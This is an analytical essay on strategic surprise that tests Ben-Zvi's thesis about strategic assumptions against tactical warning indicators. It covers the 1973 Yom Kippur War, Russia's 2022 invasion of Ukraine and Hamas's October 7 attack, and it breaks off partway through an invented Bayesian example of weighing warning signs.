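When Dayan visited the Golan on September 26, the position of Syria's surface-to-air missiles struck him most. Thirty-one batteries now covered the plateau, up from one in January, and Syria had put them at the front, where they could shield an advancing army, rather than around Damascus. The missiles would also protect Syrian troops if Israel attacked, and AMAN read the deployment as defensive, but Dayan saw no harmless reason for it. Like Nimitz before Midway, he didn't need to be certain. He pointed out to the General Staff on October 1 that Israel had villages but no enemy on the Jordanian border, an enemy but no villages on the Egyptian one,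 and both on the Syrian. "If the Syrians get to our settlements, it will be calamitous," he said.

The army sent 25 tank crews of the Seventh Armored Brigade north with some heavy artillery, laid more mines and improved the anti-tank ditches. On October 3, after Syria had moved 850 tanks into jump-off positions, Dayan reinforced the brigade again. By Ben-Zvi's count, Israel had 188 tanks on the Golan on October 5, up from 70 two weeks earlier. The Center for Israel Education's *The Agranat Commission* (2014) gives 177. By either count, Syria had more than four tanks for every Israeli one.

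So tactical indicators did overcome a strategic assumption here, early enough to matter. Ben-Zvi writes that Dayan saw war as virtually certain from September 26, but describes him as expecting only a local grab for territory. The size of the reinforcement can't settle whether Dayan misjudged what Syria wanted or what its army could do, because he might have sent a brigade to meet a raid or because he thought a brigade could stop an army. A remark of Elazar's is more useful. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse*, when he moved two tank companies up from Sinai, he told aides, "We'll have 100 tanks against their 800," and he thought that ought to be enough.

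Dayan did not apply his new view to Egypt. For another week he accepted Zeira's explanation that Tahrir 41 was an exercise. According to Ben-Zvi, he abandoned that explanation on the evening of October 4, after new photographs of the canal zone and news that Soviet aircraft had come for the advisers' families. The next morning he said at the Defense Ministry that the exercise was a cover for an attack.

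### Why the two beliefs changed at different speeds

Ben-Zvi's explanation starts from the routine that Israel and its neighbors settled into after 1967. Each side knew roughly what the other's exercises and reinforcements looked like, and both kept to tacit rules about what was acceptable near the lines. When Egypt or Syria broke the pattern, Israeli observers could see it at once. They could also assume that the other side knew it was doing so, which made the move a fairly clear sign of intent.

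There was no such threshold for capability. Soviet arms deliveries to Egypt resumed in early 1973, and 18 Mirage fighters arrived from Libya in April. Over the following months Egypt received mobile SAM-6 and shoulder-fired SAM-7 anti-aircraft missiles, two kinds of anti-tank missile and, in late August, Scud missiles that could reach Israeli cities. AMAN reported these acquisitions fully. But no single shipment contradicted the belief that Egypt could not mount a successful general attack across the canal before 1975, so Israeli leaders could reconcile each one with that belief.

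Suppose that five improvements each raise the odds of a successful crossing by half. An analyst might reasonably dismiss any one of them, yet together they multiply the odds by more than seven. Analysts would see this only if they calculated the combined effect, and a slow build-up gives them no particular occasion to do so.

The old estimate also had good sources. It came partly from Egypt's own general staff, which until 1973 had doubted that its army could absorb modern Soviet weapons and had feared that even a limited ground operation without adequate air defense would end in disaster. Sadat's expulsion of some 20,000 Soviet advisers in July 1972 looked like further proof of weakness. The estimate rested on a general picture of Arab armies, which Israel's victory in 1967 had confirmed and a shipment of missiles did little to change. By the spring of 1973 the Egyptian generals had become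 much more hopeful, but Israel's generals were still relying on the earlier Egyptian view.

This works well for Egypt but less well for Syria. An increase from one missile battery to 31 in about nine months is hardly gradual, and Dayan had thought hard about it. He took the batteries as evidence that Syria meant to attack. They were equally evidence that the Israeli air force might be unable to stop the attack, but he seems to have given that much less weight. Ben-Zvi says the leaders were unaware that the missiles might keep the air force from helping the ground troops in the first days. But according to The Jerusalem Post, Benny Peled, who took over the air force in May 1973, had warned Dayan and Elazar that the air force's plans for attacking the missiles were worthless unless Israel struck first.

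Slow change therefore can't be the whole explanation. Part of it may be that the two questions have different deadlines. When an enemy masses tanks on the border, somebody must decide within days what it means. The question of whether the air force can cope with new missiles can be postponed, and only a battle will settle it.

Ben-Zvi concluded that a threatened government has to perceive the threat, judge how large it is, and then respond. He thought writers on surprise had concentrated on the first step and assumed that a government which saw an attack coming would prepare for it. But a government with a low opinion of the enemy may prepare too little even after a warning. In his view surprise is therefore a matter of degree, since an attack the defender expects can still overwhelm it.

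### How long were the leaders certain?

Much of the revision depends on when Meir and Dayan learned that war was coming. Ben-Zvi writes that Zamir, the head of the Mossad, obtained conclusive information early on the morning of October 5 that war would begin at sunset the next day, and that Meir and Dayan received it on the 5th. If Ben-Zvi is right, they were certain of war for a full day or more without calling up the reserves, and overconfidence would be an obvious explanation.

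Ben-Zvi's date appears to be about a day off. Marwan asked for the meeting on Thursday, October 4, and Zamir flew to London the next morning and met him that night, according to The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War*. After midnight, Zamir was working out how to word his message, according to RealClearHistory's *Israel Learned War Was Coming, But Too Late* (2021). Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 a.m. on October 6, about ten hours before the attack, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. A later passage in Ben-Zvi's article gives the better date, saying that the leaders' remaining doubts disappeared on the morning of October 6, after a conclusive warning from a highly reliable source.

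The confusion has at least two possible origins. *'Odds of war lower than low'* (Gross, 2018) dates Zamir's written report to October 5. There was also an earlier alert, which Zamir's assistant, Alfred Eini, described to the Agranat Commission. He said Marwan had reported on the night of October 4 to 5 that war was about to break out under cover of an exercise. Israel National News reported that the alert never reached Meir, and that Eini suspected Zamir had been half asleep when he first heard it.

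Ben-Zvi also claims that by the morning of October 5 every leading figure except Zeira had completely abandoned the idea that war was impossible that year. He plainly means more than that they thought war possible, since a person can think that and still not expect war. For Elazar, the minutes are evidence against this stronger claim. At that day's General Staff meeting, he accepted Zeira's estimate and said, "I do not think that they are about to launch a war," according to Ynetnews' *How Israel's generals were taken by 'complete surprise' in 1973* (2018). He suggested that the Arabs might be massing troops to impress the United Nations. He still raised the alert because he had no proof that they would not attack, and he counted on a further warning if they did.

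The evidence about Dayan is mixed. Ynetnews' *Agranat files hint at consistent military problems* reports that he told the commission he could not be sure of full-scale war from what he saw. JTA's *Dayan, Barlev Explain What Occurred Prior to the Eruption of the War* reports that after the war he also insisted the intelligence had given no grounds to assume war was at hand. But he had good reason to say this, because the opposition was accusing the government of gross negligence. Ben-Zvi's portrait has the opposite problem, because it draws heavily on a book by Arie Braun, Dayan's former military aide. Dayan probably thought on October 5 that an attack was quite likely but was not yet sure of it.

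Meir seems to have been in much the same state, worried but unconvinced. That would fit the cable her government sent that day, asking the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to assure Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel would not attack them. According to Tsoref's *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, a note on the cable mentioned equipment that Israel would want at once if war did come.

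The political scientist Janice Gross Stein, in *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), explains the days before the final warning better than Ben-Zvi does. She blames the surprise of 2023 partly on politicians who were unwilling to question their intelligence services, but she argues that in 1973 the politicians did question them. Meir asked three days before the war why AMAN was so confident, and she and Dayan pressed Zeira and Elazar again on October 5. They accepted the answers because they believed AMAN's listening devices were on and had picked up nothing. Meir testified that knowing about the devices had made her confident that war would not start without warning. This was a mistake about Israel's own warning system, and leaders could make it whatever they thought of Arab intentions or Arab armies. Ben-Zvi could not consider it in 1995 because the key documents came out only in 2012. The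 mistake does not explain anything that happened after the warning arrived at 3:50 on Saturday morning.

### The decisions of October 6

Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers at 8:05 a.m. Elazar wanted to bomb Syria before the attack began and to call up 200,000 reservists. Dayan opposed both and proposed calling up 50,000 to 60,000 men, enough for the air force and one armored division on each front, with more to follow that night if necessary. According to the minutes in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Zeira still doubted that there would be a war, because he thought the Arabs knew they would lose.

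The minutes do not support Ben-Zvi's claim that Dayan's partial mobilization became Israel's official posture. Meir sided with Elazar in the argument over numbers, saying that if there really was a war, Israel should be in the best position possible. By the end of the meeting, Dayan said that the chief of staff should call up the entire reserve. Ben-Zvi does acknowledge that Meir authorized a large-scale mobilization, which he dates to less than five hours before the war. The argument therefore took up some of the little time left.

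Meir sided with Dayan against the air strike. Elazar said a strike would give Israel a huge advantage and save many lives. Dayan replied that Israel could not risk one this time, because the world would call it the aggressor. Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days, and Kissinger had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors never to leave Israel open to the charge of starting a war. Tsoref adds that foreign governments had tolerated a first strike in 1967 from a small country under open threat, but would be less forgiving now that Israel's borders lay far from its cities. Meir had also been foreign minister when Israel had to withdraw after its Sinai campaign, and she did not want to start another war without American consent. At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, and Kissinger passed the promise on to the Soviets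 and Egyptians.

These reasons could explain the refusal without any misjudgment of Arab armies. Stein had made a similar point in earlier work that Ben-Zvi quotes, writing that Dayan "gave greatest weight to the international political implications of military action". Ben-Zvi accepted this but argued that Dayan felt able to put diplomacy first because he thought the military disadvantage would be marginal.

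The best evidence for Ben-Zvi's view is a remark Meir made the next day. By the afternoon of October 7, Syrian units were close to the bridges over the Jordan and the Egyptians had surrounded many of the Israeli outposts on the canal. Meir said that if Israel were ever in such a situation again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start." Striking first would have done no less diplomatic damage than it would have the day before, and Israel needed American weapons more than ever, but she now thought waiting did more harm than she had expected. Tsoref found that she voiced this regret only once in the war, on its worst day, so it is weaker evidence than a considered judgement would be. Still, it suggests that her choice had rested on how well she expected the army to absorb the first blow.

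Other testimony points the same way. Dayan told the commission that he had been "fairly certain of our capabilities to hold off a first strike". He also admitted that Israel had not properly evaluated the Arabs' offensive forces, as Daily News Egypt's *Declassified documents show Israeli blunders in 1973 war* (2008) reports. Elazar believed that the other side did not stand a chance, according to Israel National News' *New testimony on Yom Kippur War released*. (Dayan was probably less complacent than his generals. Rabinovich writes that he told them the day before the war that they did not take the Arabs seriously enough.)

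This confidence outlasted the start of the war. On the evening of October 6 Elazar told the government that the Syrian attacks had been repelled. Deputy Prime Minister Yigal Allon called the situation satisfactory in a summary for Kissinger, which was sent to the Israeli embassy in Washington at 1:30 the next morning. Poor communications with the front were partly to blame, since the leaders were working from false reports, but those reports also matched what they had expected to hear.

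### What is left of the 1976 thesis

The original thesis still describes Zeira and AMAN's research department. It also describes Elazar on October 5 better than Ben-Zvi conceded in 1995, although Elazar relied on AMAN's certainty as much as on any belief of his own. It fails for Dayan on the Golan. Leaders evidently do sometimes abandon their strategic assumptions, and Dayan's case suggests that they do so more easily when the enemy breaks a familiar pattern and a mistake would be intolerable.

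Ben-Zvi's phrase "without reassessment" also applies to capability. In his account, even after Dayan and Elazar accepted that war was coming, neither reconsidered whether the regular army could hold both fronts if missiles kept the air force away. The belief that it could is not a strategic assumption in the 1976 sense, because it concerns what would happen in an attack rather than when one would come. Including such beliefs makes the thesis easier to confirm, perhaps too easy, since nearly every army that loses its opening battle has in some sense misjudged what the enemy could do. A case should count for the revised thesis only if evidence from before the battle shows that leaders held such a belief and prepared less because of it. Elazar's remark about the 100 tanks is such evidence for 1973.

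Korea is another example, and Ben-Zvi listed it in 1995 among the wars that seemed to show the same kind of misperception. By late November MacArthur knew that China was in the war, but he badly underestimated its force and went ahead with his offensive.

Ben-Zvi also advised defenders to pay less attention to the overall military balance and more to the particular operation, however limited, that the forces in front of them could carry out. This would have been good advice in 1973. An Israeli analyst who asked whether Egypt could defeat Israel would have correctly answered no. But Sadat's plan required the Egyptian army only to cross the canal and hold a narrow strip of land under the protection of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

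## Two later attacks: Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

Ben-Zvi based his thesis on past surprise attacks and revised it after re-examining one of them. A pattern found that way may fit only those cases, so later attacks are a better test. On February 24, 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south, after American officials had said publicly for weeks that it would. On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked Israel, whose leaders had not expected such an attack. Hamas broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

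### One build-up and several readings of it

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved about 100,000 troops close to Ukraine and then withdrew some of them. It started building up forces there again in the autumn. By mid-February 2022 the American government estimated that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, including separatist fighters in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting since 2014. Private companies were selling satellite photographs of the camps, so every interested government could see roughly the same buildup.

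The Americans and the British concluded that President Vladimir Putin meant to invade. William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn against it. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

France and Germany doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of staff, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would bring Russia enormous losses and that Russia had other options. In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, said he believed Putin had not yet decided whether to attack. Kahl was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave by road.

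The Ukrainian government was publicly the most skeptical. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that foreign leaders were spreading panic, and his defense minister said that Russia had not yet formed a strike group capable of invading. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, lists this as a case in which the United States and Britain gave Zelensky the planned invasion date and he chose to disregard it.

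The doubts rested on two reasonable arguments. The first was that an invasion would be irrational, because Russia would suffer heavy casualties, severe sanctions and serious damage to its reputation for something it might partly get by threats. The second was that Russia's force was too small. By a common rule of thumb, an occupier who meets resistance needs about 20 soldiers for every thousand inhabitants. Ukraine had some 40 million people, so Russia would have needed 800,000 soldiers, more than four times what it had assembled.

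The doubters could also reasonably explain the troops as a way to back up Russia's demands. In December 2021 Russia had published draft treaties demanding, among other things, that NATO stop expanding, and in February 2022 the French president and the German chancellor both went to Moscow to talk. Stalin had also believed that the German army on his border was there to back up demands, but he never received any.

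Some indicators fitted a bluff less well. Reuters reported in late January that Russia had moved blood supplies, which don't keep for long, up to its troops. On February 20 Belarus announced that Russian units on its territory for an exercise would stay past the scheduled end. A careful bluffer might do both if he expected Western intelligence to notice, but he would use up resources for a rather small gain in credibility.

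By most accounts the Americans had intelligence about Russia's actual plans, so open-mindedness alone doesn't explain why they differed from the French. They told their allies more about their conclusions than about their sources. The American and British governments had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A French analyst who discounted their warning was acting somewhat as Stalin did when he discounted Churchill's, though France had much less at stake if the warning was true.

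### The opposite error about Kyiv

Most of those who correctly predicted the invasion misjudged how it would go. According to congressional sources quoted in the American press, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told lawmakers in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Russians never took the city and had withdrawn from the area by early April. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

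This is the distinction between intention and capability that Ben-Zvi drew in his revision, but here, unusually, different governments misjudged each one. Washington and London read Russia's intention correctly but overestimated its capability. Paris, Berlin and much of official Kyiv judged capability better, since the Russian army was indeed too small for the invasion, but they wrongly inferred that Putin would therefore not attempt it. That inference assumed Putin shared their estimate, and he didn't. Burns told Congress in March that the plan had been to seize Kyiv within two days, and Putin would not have thought he needed 800,000 soldiers for that.

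So the Americans understood Putin's intention but made much the same mistake as he did about how the fighting would go. They may have found an invasion believable partly because they thought it would work, but they also had intelligence on his plans, which would have pointed to war whatever they thought of the Ukrainian army.

Ben-Zvi's list of things that photographs don't show also helps explain the American error. Analysts could count Russian tanks and aircraft, and they knew how much Moscow had spent on modernizing its forces since 2008. They had much less evidence about Russian logistics and command, or about whether Ukrainians would fight for a government they often complained about. The Afghan army had collapsed in days six months earlier, which probably made a Ukrainian collapse seem more likely. Analysts reviewed their estimate of Russia's intentions every time another Russian unit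 arrived, but no event before February 24 forced them to check their estimate of how the war would go.

The mistake affected policy. Western governments closed their embassies in Kyiv, and before the invasion they sent mainly light weapons that a guerrilla movement could use after the army's defeat. Governments that expected the army to last three days had little reason to send it howitzers, though they also had other reasons for holding back, including the fear of provoking Russia.

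### What the doubts cost Ukraine

Ukraine's was the only government that doubted the warning and also had to defend against the attack, so it is the one on which to test the thesis. It is unclear whether Zelensky held the assumption at all. In August 2022 he told *The Washington Post* that if he had prepared the public for war, he would have been losing $7 billion a month since the previous October and people would have fled. If that is true, his calm statements in January are poor evidence of what he believed. But he might also have given this explanation if he had simply been wrong. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, had publicly predicted a large Russian attack as early as November 2021, so the government did not have a single view.

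The indicators reached Kyiv, because the Americans were publishing them. The generals also reconsidered their expectations, at least in part, since they moved aircraft and air-defense batteries away from their usual bases shortly before the invasion, and the first Russian strikes missed many of them. But they seem not to have reconsidered enough where the main attack would come. Mykhailo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, and his co-authors at RUSI, a British defense institute, later estimated that Russia had a 12 to 1 advantage north of Kyiv because Ukraine had expected the main effort in the Donbas. This mistake resembles the American error of 1941 more than the Israeli one of 1973.

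An earlier change of mind would have helped Ukraine. Zelensky called up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion. In the south, Russian troops crossed the narrow strips of land connecting Crimea to the rest of Ukraine within hours, and by March 2 they held the city of Kherson. Mines, demolished bridges and a few more brigades could well have slowed them. In the north, the assumption did less harm than anyone could reasonably have expected, because the Russians had made assumptions of their own and had not prepared for a long fight.

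Ukraine therefore supports Ben-Zvi only in part. In Paris and Berlin, a strategic assumption clearly persisted despite many tactical indicators, but neither France nor Germany had to defend itself. In Kyiv, the public record is too mixed to say that the assumption prevailed by default.

### What Israel assumed about Hamas

Israel is a much closer match. The Israeli military's own inquiries into October 7, released on February 27, 2025, found that it had assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to the English summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Israeli intelligence thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza. In line with this view, Israel's policy was to contain Hamas or weaken it gradually, without a large military operation, according to Jewish Insider's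 *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

Besides this assessment of Hamas's intentions, Israel had also assessed its capability and judged that Hamas could not carry out a big ground attack even if it wanted to. Janice Gross Stein finds in *Bringing Politics Back In* that both beliefs were firmly in place by May 2023. That month Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, told a conference that Hamas had concluded from its 2021 war with Israel that such clashes did not serve its purposes.

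The best evidence for the first belief was that Hamas had stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Hamas also stood to lose the Qatari money that Israel was letting into Gaza and the permits that allowed thousands of Gazans to work in Israel. And Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, had said in a 2018 interview that a new war was in nobody's interest.

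An organization saving its strength for a bigger attack would also have stayed out of those two rounds. Stein compares this with 1973, when Israel had reports of how Egypt's leaders talked about war among themselves, which were accurate when they were made. In 2023 Israel inferred Hamas's aims from its inaction. The later assumption was weaker and easier for the enemy to reinforce. Hamas leaders apparently staged conversations that they knew Israel would intercept, and kept the date of the attack from their own political leadership until the last hours.

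### Jericho Wall

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, and Sinwar developed the plan after he took over in Gaza in 2017, according to DW's account of the military's findings. Israeli intelligence found a rough version in 2018 and obtained a detailed one, known in Israel as "Jericho Wall", in the spring of 2022. The plan began with a rocket barrage. Drones would knock out the cameras and remote-controlled machine guns along the fence, and gunmen on motorcycles and paragliders would then capture army posts and villages and take hostages. The plan set no date, but Israeli officers understood that Hamas would choose a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, and October 7 was both.

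The officers who read the plan thought it far too ambitious. In the most extreme scenario Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, had prepared for an attack without warning, several dozen men would cross at six to eight points. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports this from evidence given to a military review panel. On October 7 some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

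Confidence in the border fence supported this judgement. The fence ran about 40 miles, above and below ground, and had cost more than a billion dollars. Major General Eliezer Toledano, then head of Southern Command, reportedly said there was no scenario in which thousands of people would rush into Israel without the army stopping them. In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen fighters had breached an earlier version of the fence, but the army apparently never tested the new one.

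Most senior officers took Jericho Wall for a framework for building up forces. This was reasonable, since armies often write plans beyond their present means to decide what to buy and practice. But it would stop being true once Hamas had the means to carry out the plan, so someone had to keep checking its progress. The Israeli army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and took no further measures because no new intelligence had come in. In November 2022, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave a single page to a large attack above ground, and called it a raid.

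Meanwhile Hamas was acquiring the capabilities its plan required. A committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which examined the quality of the military's inquiries, found that in the year before the war Hamas had improved its ability to fire heavy barrages, send explosive drones against observation posts and breach the barrier. Like the missiles that reached Egypt in 1973, each of these improvements was easy to fit into the old estimate. Israel was watching Hamas's capabilities closely, but it focused on rockets, of which it thought Hamas had about 15,000. It had cut back intelligence collection on the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders, and only three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion.

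Some of the generals who reviewed the plan in its last year did not know that its core dated from 2018, because of an ordinary failure to pass on a file. The date mattered because a plan that the enemy has refined for five years is much harder to dismiss as a wish. Sources familiar with the panel's discussions told ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if it had known.

### Warnings from below, and a quiet holiday

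A few junior people disagreed. The best known is a sergeant, identified only as "V", in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. In July 2023 V reported that a Hamas exercise had closely followed Jericho Wall and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. In late September or early October V wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that "it is no longer a plan only on paper" (translation printed by IDA, an American defense research institute). The Israeli news site Walla reported in October 2026 that the intelligence officer rejected the raid scenario despite the warnings passed to him.

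V's argument rested on relevant evidence. An exercise that rehearses the capture of villages bears directly on whether Hamas could carry out an attack, although it doesn't show that one is coming. Officers had said they set the plan aside because they doubted Hamas could carry it out. The women soldiers who watched the fence on screens had noticed changes too. They saw Hamas drones fly close to the border every day and a replica of one of their own observation posts go up in a training camp. They say their commanders dismissed their concerns.

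In September, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited raid around Yom Kippur was likely enough to recommend striking first, according to Israeli press reports that Stein relies on. The military denies that it considered a first strike. The General Staff rejected the recommendation, but Israel sent extra infantry battalions to the border. The holiday passed quietly, and the officers became more confident in deterrence.

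AMAN had drawn the same lesson from the quiet spring of 1973, with equally little justification. Some Israeli officers believed that Sinwar had seen the battalions and decided to wait. But if the battalions had deterred him, it made little sense for the army to move troops away again, as it then did. The military later learned that Hamas had already nearly carried out the plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, without Israel noticing.

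### The last night

At about 11 p.m. on October 6 a young intelligence officer picked up signs that a Hamas commander was preparing to cross the border. The Gaza Division took the signs for routine training, and senior officers agreed when they discussed them by telephone at midnight.

Israeli intelligence also detected that Hamas members had switched on hundreds of phones with Israeli SIM cards, which would work on the Israeli side of the fence. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, discounted this because a similar number had been switched on at the same time the year before, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). One harmless precedent gave the agency some reason to ignore the phones, but only a weak one.

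At 11 p.m. a fault forced Unit 8200 to shut down a collection system that might have settled the matter, and the system came back only at 5 a.m. The unit's commander says he reported this, but the report did not reach the people making the decision. They may therefore have been reassured by the lack of further signs, as Elazar was in 1973 when he thought Zeira's listening devices were on. Zeira had withheld the fact that they were off, but nobody seems to have meant to mislead anyone in 2023.

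Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, and Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, joined further consultations between about 3:00 and 4:30 a.m. They concluded that Hamas was holding an exercise or, at worst, planning to kidnap someone. They sent a small team south to deal with infiltrators. They reportedly decided against raising the alert level on the ground in case Hamas noticed, which recalls, on a smaller scale, Stalin's fear of provocation. Nobody woke the prime minister or the defense minister before the attack began at 6:29 a.m.

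Barnea thinks the officers considered how likely an attack was but neglected how much damage it would do if they were wrong. They could have gone to full alert at dawn while still thinking an attack unlikely, as Nimitz prepared for Midway without being certain.

Barnea also allows that they may have considered the damage but underestimated it. The small team they sent fits that reading, since it was a sensible response to a kidnapping and nobody on the calls seems to have pictured anything larger. Weighing the consequences of being wrong requires knowing what the enemy can do, so the capability assessment limited this calculation as well.

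### The unit Israel created to disagree

After 1973, Israel set up a small research unit inside military intelligence to challenge the other analysts' consensus. People call it the devil's advocate unit, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is likely. If Ben-Zvi is right that beliefs prevail because nobody re-examines them, such a unit is the obvious remedy.

The unit did its job in 2023. Israel's Channel 12 reported in January 2024 that the unit's head had warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it had seen deep changes in the strategic situation. He says that two of his papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. Around the same time, the army moved two companies of Southern Command's reserve to the West Bank.

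Such units have little effect partly because of their design. Readers know that a devil's advocate has to disagree even when the consensus is right, so they learn very little from the disagreement alone. The advocate is also wrong most of the time, because the consensus is usually right. Stein writes that organizations have tried the device repeatedly and that it has failed each time because routine and hierarchy wore it down. To judge how badly the Israeli unit's readers behaved, one would want to know how often the unit had warned of war in the preceding years. Its warnings also seem to have been general, without a date or a method of attack, and Dahl found that leaders rarely act on warnings of that kind.

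Southern Command tried something similar in the last weeks before the attack, setting up "red teams", groups assigned to question the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September they reported that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and not seeking escalation, which was largely what everyone already thought. Further conclusions were due in November.

V's warnings were more informative than either, because they named a plan and compared it with a particular exercise. A unit assigned to identify what evidence would show that Hamas could carry out Jericho Wall, and then look for it, might have been more useful than one assigned to disagree. Rochefort's water message before Midway was this kind of search for evidence.

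### Did politics protect the assumption?

Stein accepts that psychology and bad organization explain much of the surprise, but she thinks they can't explain which beliefs people will defend. She attributes that to the priorities of political leaders. The government that Benjamin Netanyahu formed in December 2022 depended on two far-right parties whose main aim was to expand settlement in the West Bank. A quiet Hamas let the army concentrate on the West Bank, and Hamas's rule in Gaza kept the Palestinians divided and made a Palestinian state less likely. Both suited the two parties, so they had no reason to ask whether Hamas was really deterred.

 

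The argument also covers the opposite situation, in which intelligence conflicts with what leaders want. In March and July 2023, Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, the head of research in military intelligence, wrote to Netanyahu that the conflict over the government's plan to weaken the courts was making Israel look weak and tempting its enemies to attack. The head of the Shin Bet told Netanyahu that war was coming. Netanyahu called such warnings exaggerated, continued with the plan, and made it known that he expected detailed information to support any future warning of war.

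The distribution of troops fits her account. On October 7 Israel had about 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the Gaza border, and 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank.

The timing fits this explanation less well. The belief that Hamas was deterred dates from 2021, and the detailed version of Jericho Wall arrived in the spring of 2022, under a different coalition led by Naftali Bennett. Bennett had opposed the Qatari payments as a minister but did not stop them as prime minister. Stein claims only that political priorities reinforced the assumption, which seems right, but a government with other priorities did not revise it either. The warnings that Netanyahu dismissed were also about war in general, on several fronts. Military intelligence was sending them while its chief was saying in public that Hamas did not want to fight, so a prime minister who took them seriously might have reinforced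 the Lebanese border.

Stein writes that no report of the 2022 plan reached Netanyahu, but ynet reports that he learned of the earlier version in 2018. In October 2026, Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitch responded in a Hebrew article for ynet to a 55-page account that Netanyahu had published. They wrote that the plan had been passed to him and that the Mossad had judged that Hamas was not deterred.

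No official body has yet had the power to settle this. The panel on Jericho Wall, under the retired general Roni Numa, could examine only the military. In September 2026 Israel's High Court postponed its ruling on petitions for a state commission of inquiry until after the election, as Moshe Cohen (2026) reported for the Hebrew site Kikar HaShabbat. On November 25 the new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill to create such a commission, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill needs three more readings, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report.

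### The four conditions on October 7

The officers who decided how to defend the border clearly held the assumption, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on later recollections. Haliva and Toledano stated it before the attack, as did Netanyahu's national security adviser, who said six days beforehand that Hamas was very restrained.

The indicators reached only some of these people. Haliva and Toledano had been briefed on Jericho Wall, but Halevi says he first heard of it in late October 2023. Turgeman's committee concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, as Israel National News reports. That is fair for the military as a whole, but Halevi, on the telephone at three in the morning, was judging the SIM cards without knowing about the plan they fitted. The assumption helps to explain why he didn't know, since officers who think a plan is fantasy have little reason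 to brief a new chief of staff on it. A strategic assumption can thus keep indicators from reaching the person who might have weighed them against it, and Ben-Zvi's scheme of two competing beliefs doesn't quite capture this.

Israel did more reassessment before the 2023 attack than in 1973, through the red teams, the September alert and several consultations in one night. By the standard used for the other cases, the red teams' report probably counts as a review of Hamas's intentions, though its conclusion was wrong. Nobody with authority seems to have reviewed the assessment of Hamas's capability in the same way. In one discussion of the plan, participants suggested continuing "after the holidays".

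A different judgement would very probably have changed the outcome. With a few weeks' notice, the army could have kept September's extra battalions in place, and Sinwar might have postponed the attack again. Two or three hours' notice would not have let the army stop the attackers from breaching the fence, but the soldiers in the border bases could have been awake, armed and at their posts.

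## When it is reasonable to hold to the assumption

An analyst who predicts every week that no war will start is nearly always right. Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who worked from 1903 to 1950, told the worriers each year that there would be no war, and said he was wrong only twice. Gat, in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, quotes Zeira making a similar point about two parrots, a red one that predicts war every day and a blue one that predicts peace. Zeira asked which parrot you would believe if the blue one had been right for thousands of days.

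The stories point to a serious objection to Ben-Zvi. A few contrary signs should not overturn a belief that rests on good evidence, because most such signs have harmless causes. And all five of Ben-Zvi's cases were failures, so everyone who kept to the assumption looks stubborn. Governments may have kept to similar assumptions in dozens of other crises and been right.

### An invented example

To judge the objection, one needs a way to work out how far a given sign should change a given belief. Bayes' rule provides it, and is easiest to use with odds:

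revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it isn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an attack this week are 1 to 199, or 0.5 percent. This is a dangerous border, since these odds imply an attack about every four years. The enemy then moves troops forward. An observer thinks there is a 90 percent chance of seeing this in the week before an attack and a 10 percent chance in any other week, because armies also move troops for exercises. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 199, or about 4 percent.

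Next, the enemy's foreign advisers leave the country. The observer puts the chance of this at 50 percent if an attack is coming and at half a percent if not, whether or not troops have moved. The ratio is 100, so the odds of an attack become 900 to 199, a probability of about 82 percent.

A second observer agrees about everything except the evacuation. He has heard that the advisers are quarreling with their hosts, so he thinks there is a 10 percent chance they would leave even if no attack were coming, which lowers his ratio to 5.

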